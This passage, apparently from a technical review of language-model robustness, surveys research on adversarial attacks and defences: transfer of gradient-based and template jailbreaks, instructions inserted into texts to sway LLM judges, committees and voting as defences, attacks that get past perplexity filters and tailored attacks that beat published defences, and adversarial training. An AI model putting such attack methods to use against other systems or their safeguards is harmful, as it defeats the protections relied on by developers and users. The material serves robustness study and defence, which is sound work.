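Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found a similar divide when they measured how much computation an attack needs. To reach 50% success, gradient-based attacks needed 20 times as much computation against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. Prompts based on readable templates needed only 2.8 times as much, which suggests that larger models gain much more resistance to token strings than to ordinary language.

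They also tested whether an attacker can save computation by developing gradient-based attacks on a surrogate model that takes less computation to attack, then using them on the target. The attacks succeeded 99% of the time on the surrogate and 15% on the 8-billion-parameter target. Success on the target rose quickly at first and then levelled off, never reaching 50%. But the transferred attacks gained about five times as much success per unit of computation as direct attacks on a 4-billion-parameter relative of the target, so even weak transfer can be worthwhile for an attacker. It is unclear which model was the surrogate, since it is the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in the results but an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model in the description of the set-up. If it was the Tulu model, the drop to 15% would be less steep, because direct attacks on that model succeeded only 52% of the time.

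A low transfer rate may also mean that the target is hard to fool with any attack. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested models that grade texts by inserting instructions into those texts to change the grade. The strongest attack transferred between open-weight models 58.3% of the time, but from those models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only 35.2% of the time. Direct attacks succeeded 68.1% of the time against the open-weight models and 44.3% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The transferred attacks therefore kept 86% of the direct success rate against the open-weight models and 79% against the other two, so most of the gap in transfer rates reflects the general resistance of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

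Commercial services may also block an attack before or after the model processes it. *JailBound* (2026) reports an average transfer rate of 20.8% from a Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and higher rates for several open models. The possible reasons it gives for the gap include external filters and differences in scale and safety training.

Transfer rates can also be low because of how researchers count transfers. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers transferred to Llama Guard 2, a language model that labels unsafe text, only 1.8–3.1% of the time on one set of comments. The researchers counted a transfer only if Llama Guard had labelled the comment correctly before the attack, and it had identified only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in that set. On a set that better matched its categories, the rate was 31–42% for toxic texts.

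Average success rates also hide wide variation. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) retested strings that an earlier study had presented as nearly universal and found they transferred inconsistently, especially to models trained for safety on human preferences. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that success varied with the model, the request and the string.

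These results are weaker evidence about linearity than the image results were. All image classifiers receive the same pixels, so two similar functions should react similarly to the same change. Each language model has its own embedding table and often its own tokeniser, so the same text change can move two models' inputs in unrelated directions. Poor transfer of token strings is therefore only weak evidence against the linear view. The wide transfer of readable prompts doesn't support the linear view, because models trained to follow instructions should respond alike to the same instruction, however linear they are.

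### What each kind of averaging combines

| Method | What it combines | Errors it can cancel | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Answers from different models | Errors that only a minority of members make | One run of each model |
| Altered copies | One model's answers to edited versions of the input | Errors that depend on exact wording | One run per copy |
| Repeated sampling | Several random answers from one model to one input | Unlucky draws | One answer per sample |
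| Dropout at run time | Runs with different units switched off | Errors that depend on a few units | One run per pattern |
| Weight averaging | The weights of related models | Quirks of one training run or stage | One run of one model |

### Committees of different models

Maloyan and Namiot tested committees of language-model judges that vote on a verdict or take the median score. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that their strongest attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. Against single judges, its success rate ranged from 42.9% for Claude 3 Opus to 73.8% for a small Gemma model. The attack therefore succeeded less than half as often against the largest committee as against the most robust single judge. That committee needed about seven times the computation, but running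 the models in parallel kept the extra delay to about 8%.

These gains are larger than independent errors can explain. If the study's five judges failed independently at their measured rates, a majority of them would fail 66% of the time. Maloyan acknowledges that the usual theorem about majority votes doesn't apply, because it requires each member to be right more than half the time, and suggests that different architectures make less correlated errors. But even with no correlation, a majority would still fail 66% of the time. A more likely reason for the gains, which Maloyan also mentions, is that the attacks were tuned to one judge and worked less well on the others. The make-up of the committees may also matter, since the study lists only five judges but reports a committee of seven.

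Committees of similar models seem to help less. Maloyan observed this in preliminary tests but gives no precise estimate.

A committee can also average its members' probabilities instead of counting votes. Let $P_i$ be the probabilities of member $i$ before an attack, $P_i'$ those after it, and $D$ a suitable measure of the difference between them. Maloyan proves that, for $k$ members,

$$D\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i P_i,\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i P_i'\right) \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_i D(P_i, P_i')$$

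The average is therefore never more sensitive than its members are on average, though it may be more sensitive than the best of them.

Averaging raw scores is riskier, because one member can outweigh the rest. If the correct answer leads by 2 in two models and trails by 10 in a third, it trails by 2 in the average, even though a vote would choose it. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that fragile members limit an ensemble of text classifiers, and that a component that weights the members can favour the wrong ones.

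### Voting over altered copies of one input

Randomised smoothing averages over noisy copies of an image, but a token can't be changed slightly. The nearest equivalent for text is to change or delete some tokens at random in each copy and take a majority vote on the model's outputs. Suppose an attack works only if ten particular tokens stay intact, and each copy changes 10% of the tokens at random. The attack then survives in 35% of copies, and in a majority of eleven copies only about 15% of the time. An attack that works through its meaning would survive far more often, because changing a few words usually leaves the meaning intact.

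The alterations also damage harmless inputs, as Chan and colleagues' random token swaps did. In a small test of GPT-4o-mini, Maloyan made 100 harmless edits, such as inserting a word or varying the punctuation, across 20 prompts. Only 5% of the edits left the generated text exactly the same. Many of the changed replies may have been equally good, and the model ran only once on each prompt, so some might have changed without any edit. Even so, whole texts would rarely match, so the method needs short answers or verdicts to count as votes.

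### Why repeated sampling is not model averaging

Sampling many answers from one language model and taking the most common reduces the effect of chance in any single answer, but all the answers come from the same weights. In the notation of Bayesian averaging, they are samples from $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ for one fixed $\theta$. More samples give a better estimate of that distribution, but not of what a model with other weights would answer.

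Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over three samples is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 98%. If an attack lowers the model's chance of a right answer to 40%, the vote over 101 samples is right only about 2% of the time. Voting over repeated samples therefore makes the model's more likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. For models that reason before answering, repeated sampling can still help by combining many lines of reasoning, but the same weights produce them all. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier work found that sampling more randomly did not solve the problem of one model's outputs being too similar.

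The benefit of voting under attack depends on how the errors are spread across problems. Rajeev and colleagues ran each maths problem several times with three irrelevant additions, and reported a combined error rate of 4.5% for R1, compared with 1.5% without the additions. That rate could mean that every problem had a 4.5% chance of failing on each run, in which case a majority vote over seven runs would almost never be wrong. It could also mean that 4.5% of the problems failed on every run, in which case voting would change nothing.

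### Dropout at run time and averaged weights

Leaving dropout on when a model answers creates many slightly different networks, which is a rough substitute for training several models and takes less compute. But these networks share nearly all their weights and were trained together, so they probably share most of their weaknesses. Many large language models are trained without dropout, and switching off units in such a model may only make it perform worse.

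Averaging the weights of several models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, but its output can differ greatly from the average of their predictions. For example, a tiny network that computes $abx$ from an input $x$ and two weights $a$ and $b$ returns $x$ both when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = b = -1$. Averaging these two sets of weights gives $a = b = 0$, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Practitioners therefore average models that started from the same pretrained weights or come from successive stages of one training run, and such models have much in common.

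None of the committee and transfer studies above tested either method on language models. The closest evidence comes from Pan's 2026 work on image classifiers, where a running average of the weights stayed robust after the latest weights lost robustness. This suggests that weight averaging can protect against a sudden failure late in training, but it does not show that averaging removes weaknesses present throughout training.

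### Attackers who know about the averaging

In the 2014 test, averaging twelve networks gave no measurable protection when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and very little when it targeted a single member. The committee results for language models are more favourable. However, it is unclear whether Maloyan and Namiot tuned their attacks to the committee or to a single judge, and how well committees would resist attackers who adapt.

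Evidence from tests with informed attackers is less encouraging. Yuan and colleagues averaged the logits of a few text classifiers and made attacks against the average, which fooled other classifiers more often than attacks made against a single one. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) likewise reports that a reading-comprehension attack transferred better when it was developed on two copies of a model with different random seeds. Although averaging should protect an ensemble, it can also help an attacker find the weaknesses its models share, because it shrinks the part of the gradient that is peculiar to each model and the search then follows the part they have in common.

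*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models that receive images through several vision encoders at once. Under strong gradient-based attacks, the least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole system. These systems combine the encoders' outputs before the language model answers, instead of taking a majority vote, so one badly disturbed encoder can affect the answer.

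Voting over altered copies faces the same problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that several defences, including the voting method of Robey and colleagues, were reported to stop almost all attacks when the attacks were fixed in advance. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks tailored to each defence beat 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time.

A committee of models should still make an informed attacker's task harder. In Fort's experiments, requiring one perturbation to work on two texts at once roughly halved its power. If the same holds for one text and several models, the control an attacker needs would grow roughly in proportion to the number of models that must fail. The computation the defender needs to run the models also grows roughly in proportion to their number.

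## Whether regularisation makes language models robust

The regularisation explanation came from work on image classifiers, which trained many times on the same small labelled dataset and could fit its chance patterns. Large language models learn mostly from pretraining, in which they predict the next token in an enormous body of text and see most of it only about once. Classical overfitting is therefore unlikely to cause their weaknesses, at least before developers fine-tune them on much smaller datasets.

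### One pass through the training text

An overfitted language model has a lower loss on its training text than on new text. During a single pass through the training text, the model's loss on each batch is computed before it trains on that batch, so the training loss already estimates the loss on new text. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found almost no gap between the two losses for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, even without weight decay.

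Weight decay still lowered the model's final training loss, but it did so by changing how fast the model learned. If each training step moves a weight vector $w$ by a distance of about $\eta$, it turns the vector by an angle of about $\eta/\|w\|$. Weight decay keeps the vector short, so the same step turns it further. A step of 0.01 turns a vector of length 10 by 0.001 radians and a vector of length 5 by 0.002 radians. D'Angelo and colleagues then trained a model without weight decay, adjusting its learning rate so that $\eta/\|w\|$ matched that of the model with weight decay throughout training. With 32-bit numbers, the loss followed the same curve, but with the 16-bit numbers that developers usually prefer, training broke down without weight decay.

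*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports no benefit from weight decay when billion-parameter models were trained on a single pass through 96 billion tokens. The models learned faster without it. The two studies differ on whether weight decay improves the loss, but it did not work by preventing overfitting in either.

Dropout seems to harm language models during single-epoch pretraining. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, pretrained BERT and two Pythia models with different amounts of dropout. The models without dropout had the lowest loss and did best on tests of grammar and question answering. GPT-2 and BERT used a dropout rate of 10%, but the developers of newer models such as Llama report none.

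Fort's attacks on pretrained Pythia models showed that models still fail on crafted inputs after this kind of training. A language model can therefore be vulnerable even when its loss on new text is about the same as its training loss.

This rules out only the narrowest version of the regularisation view. A model may predict new text as well as its training text and still have outputs that change sharply with small changes to sequences that hardly ever occur in either. A regulariser that reduced this sensitivity might help even if the model does not overfit.

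### Fine-tuning and repeated text

The classical picture fits fine-tuning better, because developers often train on a small labelled dataset several times. For this reason, Liu and colleagues used dropout when they fine-tuned their BERT models, even those pretrained without it.

Overfitting may also return to pretraining, since computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a model trained on the same text 100 times. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose until the end of training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when the amount of text is fixed, the best weight decay is 30 times the usual value.

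The same strong weight decay can make models worse when text is plentiful. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the loss of models that saw their data once, regardless of the computing budget. When the data was repeated, the same change reduced a coefficient measuring the harm from repetition by about 70%.

Averaging helps with scarce data too. "Pre-training under infinite compute" found that an ensemble of separately trained models could reach a much lower loss than a single well-regularised model. A student model an eighth of the ensemble's size kept 83% of the benefit.

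Both of the old remedies improve prediction of new text from the same source, which is the problem they were designed for. This doesn't show whether they also protect against crafted inputs. D'Angelo and colleagues found that in image networks trained for many passes over the data, weight decay combined with a large learning rate favours solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. Adversarial examples change the input instead, and a network that is insensitive to changes in its weights could still be sensitive to changes in its input.

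### Generative pretraining

Pretraining is also a form of generative training. According to the 2014 hypothesis, image classifiers failed on adversarial inputs because they lacked such training. The one generative model tested in 2014 failed too, but today's language models learn from far more data.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned such models into classifiers and attacked them. They used the Pythia family, pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5, pretrained on 18 trillion. They replaced each model's final matrix with one that gives a score per class, then fine-tuned the whole model for three passes over 20,000 labelled examples. An attack that used gradients to choose a short string of extra tokens made the smallest Pythia model misclassify nearly all the film reviews it had previously classified correctly.

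Generative pretraining is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. It may still help, but the experiment could not measure this because it had no matching models without pretraining. Howe and colleagues cite several studies of image classifiers in which more unlabelled pretraining data improved robustness.

The protection may be weak because a classifier doesn't use everything the generative model learned. That model could estimate the probability $p(x)$ of a text $x$, while the classifier computes only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given that text. The classifier must choose a label even if the text is extremely improbable.

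A separate filter can use $p(x)$ to reject texts with a high perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Howe and colleagues built such a filter, but one of their attacks got past it on a sample of texts by using tokens to which a small language model assigns high probability. Modelling $p(x)$ can thus expose gibberish, but it gives less protection when the attacker also has a model of ordinary text.

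### Why standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Regularisation could also directly limit how sharply the model's output changes with its input, by imposing a Lipschitz bound. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no such bound if its inputs can be any size.

The proof is simplest when each of the $N$ positions holds a single number $x_j$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of these numbers:

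$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}$$

where $a$ is a constant that depends on the trained weights. When $x_i = 0$, every score $a x_i x_j$ is zero and all positions get the same weight. The slope there is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\text{Var}(x) + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the numbers at all positions. The variance can be as large as we like, so the slope can be too.

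Suppose $a = 1$ and three positions hold the numbers 0, $s$ and $-s$. The slope at the position holding 0 is 1 when $s = 1$, 67 when $s = 10$ and 6,667 when $s = 100$. When $s = 100$, changing the 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to about 58 and raises the weight on the position holding 100 from one third to two thirds.

Kim and colleagues obtained a bound by basing the scores on distance instead of dot products:

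$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|q_i - k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are linear transformations of the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is the number of coordinates in each. The bound holds only if the same matrix produces both. Positions whose $k_j$ is far from $q_i$ now receive almost no weight, so they barely affect the output. In the example with three numbers, the slope becomes 1.4 when $s = 1$ and about 1.0 when $s$ is 10 or 100. The bound on the whole layer depends on the layer's weights and the length of the text, but not on the size of the inputs.

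Models with distance-based attention can predict text about as well as standard models. Kim and colleagues trained small models to predict text one character at a time, with a fixed learning rate. The best standard model had a loss of 1.017 on new text, and the best model with distance-based attention had 1.008, though it needed 12 layers instead of 8. They also trained versions that divided each attention layer's output by its bound, so that the layer could not amplify any change. These had a loss of 1.079 with 8 layers and 1.029 with 16. They did not test whether any of the models resisted attacks.

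A normalisation step keeps the inputs to attention within a fixed size, which makes the lack of a global bound less worrying. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes standard attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz, because a bound exists within any limited region but grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that for inputs of limited size the bound grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. In BERT and GPT-2, the measured steepness on real text grew more slowly, as about $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, a text 100 times as long would make attention about 3 times as steep, compared with 10 times in the worst case.

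### Transformers trained with a bound

A Lipschitz bound on attention alone doesn't bound the whole transformer. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) set out to bound every part of the model throughout training.

They started with the residual connections. If a layer adds its output to its input, the bound can double at every layer even when the layer itself has a bound of 1. After 24 such additions it would be about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues instead used a weighted average,

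$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{block}(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. This has a bound of 1 if the block does. They also shrank the attention scores and removed the usual normalisation steps.

Newhouse and colleagues then limited every weight matrix after each training step. Their two main methods limit the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. Spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix until the largest value meets the limit, whereas spectral capping reduces only the values above the limit. With a limit of 2, for example, normalisation turns singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 into 2, 0.5 and 0.25, and capping turns them into 2, 1 and 0.5. In practice, they used fast approximations of capping.

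They tested both methods on transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Limit per matrix and method | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (standard model) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1, normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
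| 8, capping | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8, normalisation | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16, normalisation | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 was much worse at predicting text than the standard model, with a perplexity of about 156 (a loss of 5.05) compared with 27. Matching the standard model required both the enormous bound and four times as much text. On the much easier task of predicting the works of Shakespeare, a small transformer with a bound below 2 got 60% of tokens right and had a lower loss than the published baseline, though that baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

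A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to be useful. If the right token leads by 10, the bound guarantees that it stays ahead only when the embeddings change by less than about $10^{-263}$, which is far smaller than the gap between neighbouring values in a computer's usual number formats. As with AlexNet, the bound is so large because it multiplies the worst cases of successive layers.

The largest activation across 393,000 tokens of text was only 160, which suggests that the model operates far from this worst case. But small activations don't prove that the model is smooth. For example, $\tanh(1000x)$ never exceeds 1, yet its slope at zero is 1,000. The activations also came from ordinary text, while an attacker would look for other kinds of input.

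Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, show how loose such bounds can be. They proved that in very wide ReLU networks with random weights and no constant terms, the true Lipschitz constant grows with the number of hidden layers $L$ only as $\sqrt{1 + \ln L}$. Going from 1 layer to 100 multiplies this expression by 2.4, whereas a bound that doubled at every layer would grow by a factor of about $10^{30}$. However, training could make a network much steeper, and the proof does not cover attention.

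Even the bound of 10 may be too weak for text. Newhouse and colleagues kept each embedding to a size of at most 1, so swapping one token for another can move an embedding by up to 2, and the bound then allows the output to move by up to 20. But any two outputs should differ by at most about 16 anyway, because the model multiplies its final scores by 8 and no earlier activation has a size above 1. The bound therefore adds no guarantee for the most distant token swaps.

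Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on image classifiers without attention, using CIFAR-10. Two networks, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, each classified about 45% of unchanged images correctly. As attacks grew stronger, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly. Dividing all the logits by a constant can lower the bound without changing any decision, but here the attacker did need larger changes to the images. The two networks were also trained with different algorithms, so the bound may not be the only reason for the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether the bounded transformers would resist token swaps better than the standard one.

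### Model size

Howe and colleagues tested whether larger models learn smoother functions on their own, which would make added regularisation unnecessary. They used Pythia classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers of 0.5 to 14 billion. Both families are much smaller and older than today's leading models.

The models performed six classification tasks: recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the more harmless of two replies, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. An attack succeeded if it changed a verdict that had been correct. This definition separates mistakes due to fragility from mistakes due to a lack of ability.

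Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the success rate of the gradient-based attack fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% for the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the task of comparing word lengths. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had some advantage on film reviews and harmlessness but none on spam.

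Overfitting does not easily explain these differences between tasks. Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly, so both small and large models had learned to recognise new spam, but this did not ensure that they were robust.

Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, and here larger models were consistently more robust. They believe this is because the models had been through safety training, and larger models may learn more from it. If so, the improvement comes from the training, and size only makes the training more effective.

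### Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training reduced the attacks' success rate much more reliably than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

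Five rounds of adversarial training add only 1,000 altered texts, compared with the 20,000 examples used for fine-tuning. On spam, an attack with a fixed budget fooled undefended Pythia models about half the time, even though they had been pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used for pretraining, an attack with the same budget succeeded less than 10% of the time.

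Howe and colleagues also trained some models on texts with random tokens added. This is the closest text equivalent of the random-noise training that hardly helped against FGSM in 2014. It lowered the success rate of the gradient-based attack on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. By contrast, training against the gradient-based attack also protected models of all sizes against a weaker attack that was not used in their training.

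The evidence therefore favours training aimed at worst cases over general regularisation. The comparison is uneven, though, because the studies of weight decay, dropout and bounded transformers described here did not test robustness on text. They show that these methods often reduce ordinary performance, but not how much protection they might give.

Adversarial training also doesn't seem to make the whole function smoother. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models to classify spam with the attacker's tokens always at the end of the text, then tested them with the tokens elsewhere. When the tokens came nine tenths of the way through, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. No model resisted reliably when the tokens came at the beginning, although the researchers ran this test only once because of its cost. The models seem to have learned to resist a certain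 kind of attack in a certain place.

### The cost of attack and defence

No amount of training made the attacks impossible. Success rose smoothly with the computation spent on an attack, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. Howe and colleagues therefore asked how much computation an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2%, and how this grows with the computation spent on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship is roughly a straight line, so

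$$C_{\text{attack}} \approx k\, C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

The slope $s$ was below 1 for every size of Pythia model tested on spam. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much computation to make the attacker use twice as much. For a given model, the attacker therefore gains the advantage as both sides use more computation.

Larger models shifted this line in the defender's favour. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness. Each round took more computation, but so did attacks on these models. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model could take more computation than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as an extrapolation, and it assumes that the attacker uses the method the model was trained against. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack was new to the model.

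### Training against changes to embeddings

Much of the cost of adversarial training comes from the search for harmful tokens. An alternative is to change the embeddings or a later layer's activations directly, which lets the defender follow the gradient as in image attacks. If $e$ is the list of embeddings in a text with the correct output $y$, training then minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(e + \delta,\, y)$$

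where $L$ is the loss. When $\epsilon$ is small and the loss is nearly linear, this is approximately $L(e, y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_e L\|_2$. The training therefore acts as a penalty on the length of the input gradient at each example. If the gradient has a length of 3 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, it adds 0.3 to the loss. Weight decay has no such direct connection to the slope at the inputs that matter.

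Howe and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Casper and colleagues and by Xhonneux and colleagues that used methods of this kind. Howe and colleagues say these methods find examples to train on more efficiently than token search and suggest that they could shift the balance towards the defender, but did not test this.

Fort's experiments showed that an attacker has far more freedom when changing vectors than when changing tokens. A model that resisted every vector change up to a certain size would also resist any token swap that changed the vectors by no more than that amount.

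Choosing the size of $\epsilon$ is difficult. A small $\epsilon$ may not reach any other token, so the output could still jump between tokens, as Janiak and colleagues saw between prompts. An $\epsilon$ large enough to include other tokens would also include words with different meanings, so the training would push the model to treat "good" and "bad" alike.

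## Why language models answer nonsense with confidence

Language models answer many nonsensical inputs with confidence because they react too little when words are missing or scrambled, so they keep the same answer even after the input has stopped making sense. Adversarial examples exploit the opposite problem, in which a model reacts too much to a small change.

Goodfellow and colleagues traced failures on both adversarial and nonsensical inputs to linearity, because a linear model's logits keep growing as an input moves away from the data. One of their results suggests that the two failures are at least partly separate. Training a network to reject plain noise did not improve its accuracy on ordinary digits, but adversarial training did.

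Linear extrapolation is also more limited in text. The embeddings in a nonsensical text come from the same table as those in a sensible one, so they are no larger, even before normalisation. Most nonsensical text is unusual because of how it combines tokens.

### Questions cut to one word

The question about Tesla that shrank to "did" came from a procedure called input reduction. Feng and colleagues defined the importance of a word $x_i$ in a text $x$ as the drop in the probability of the model's original answer $y$ when that word is removed:

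$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

They estimated this drop from the input gradient and recalculated it after each deletion. They tried this on three networks, none of which was a transformer, for reading comprehension (the SQuAD dataset), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about photographs (VQA). The shortest inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA.

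The procedure kept the answer the same by design, so the surprising results are how short the questions became and how little the confidence fell. The rise in confidence in the Tesla example is less surprising, because the procedure first deletes words with negative importance, which are words whose deletion makes the model more confident.

People did far worse on the reduced questions, which looked almost random to them. When shown a reduced question and one of the same length made by deleting random words, they preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time. One example used a passage about where two American football teams trained and the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The procedure deleted "Broncos" first, so people could no longer tell which team the question was about. The model's confidence stayed near 0.9 until only "Where did practice Super?" remained.

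Feng and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is overconfidence, which may come from overfitting. Late in training, a network can lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without becoming more accurate on new data. But when the researchers repeated the procedure on copies of the reading-comprehension model saved after each pass through the data, the early copies gave similar results, so overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause.

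The other explanation is that deleting one word can sharply change the importance of another, and the gradient at the original question doesn't reveal this. Suppose the score for an answer is 2 when words A and B are both present, 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone, and 2 with neither. Deleting A first would lower the score by 2, while deleting B first would leave it unchanged, so B is deleted. Deleting A then leaves the score unchanged too. In one real question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted.

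A model that added up a separate contribution from each word could not behave like this, so these networks were not linear in their input words. Feng and colleagues cited the 2014 linear explanation as a possible reason for overconfidence on unusual inputs, but did not test it.

Reduced inputs also transferred when Feng and colleagues gave 150 of them, from SNLI, to a second network with a different design. It made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. Both networks could have learned the same word associations, because some words in SNLI are so closely associated with one label that a model can learn to guess the answer from only one of the two sentences. The networks might instead extrapolate in the same way, but that explanation is less simple.

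### Rewarding uncertainty

Feng and colleagues then trained the networks to be unsure about reduced inputs. They measured uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. With three labels it is 1.10 for an even split and 0.11 for probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%. Training maximised

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

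where $\tilde{x}$ runs over the reduced inputs and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

| Task | Shortest input before | Shortest input after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 2.27 words | 4.97 words | 77.41% | 78.03% |
| Sentence pairs | 1.50 words | 2.20 words | 85.71% | 85.72% |
| Questions about photographs | 2.30 words | 2.87 words | 61.61% | 61.54% |

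The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's score on the reduced reading-comprehension questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61 out of 100, so the remaining words made more sense, though the questions were still much harder than the originals. Training on questions shortened at random did not help, just as random noise had helped image classifiers little in 2014.

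This supports the regularisation view only in part, because the entropy term is a regulariser that makes the model more sensitive to missing words. Lipschitz bounds and adversarial training aim to make a model less sensitive, which could keep it confident for longer as words are removed. Errors on adversarial inputs and confidence on nonsense may therefore need opposite remedies.

### Scrambled sentences

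Transformers are also confident about scrambled text. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa models as classifiers and tested them on sentences whose meaning had been destroyed. They used nine methods, such as shuffling the words, sorting them alphabetically, or replacing the least important half with random tokens. Depending on the method, crowd workers judged 80–100% of the results meaningless, compared with 8% of ordinary sentences.

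| Task | Same answer after shuffling | Expected by chance | Average confidence, meaningless inputs | Average confidence, ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 79.4% | 33.3% | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 88.4% | 50.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.8% | 50.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

When people tried to label 450 of the ruined sentence pairs, they were right 35% of the time, close to chance, compared with 77% on the originals.

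If a classifier gave each word a fixed score and added the scores, shuffling the words would never change its answer, because the order of the scores doesn't affect their sum. Such a classifier is linear in the words, and RoBERTa behaved much like one. This differs from the extrapolation that the 2014 paper described, because a shuffled review contains the same words the model used to judge the original.

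Those words are also good evidence of a review's label. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on shuffled film reviews alone, and it classified 92.0% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 94.0% for the usual model. High confidence in the label of a shuffled review is therefore partly justified if the task is to guess the original label. It is harder to justify for some other inputs. When Gupta and colleagues replaced one of two questions with a single important word copied from the other, the model judged the two to have the same meaning 98.9% of the time. It had apparently learned that shared words signal a paraphrase.

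Gupta and colleagues tried three standard ways of making a model's confidence match its accuracy, including label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less certain labels. All three improved the match on ordinary sentence pairs but made little difference on pairs with reordered words, where the model still kept its answer 80–82% of the time. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did slightly worse than smaller ones. A recurrent network without language-model pretraining failed about as often as RoBERTa, so neither the transformer design nor pretraining can be the whole cause.

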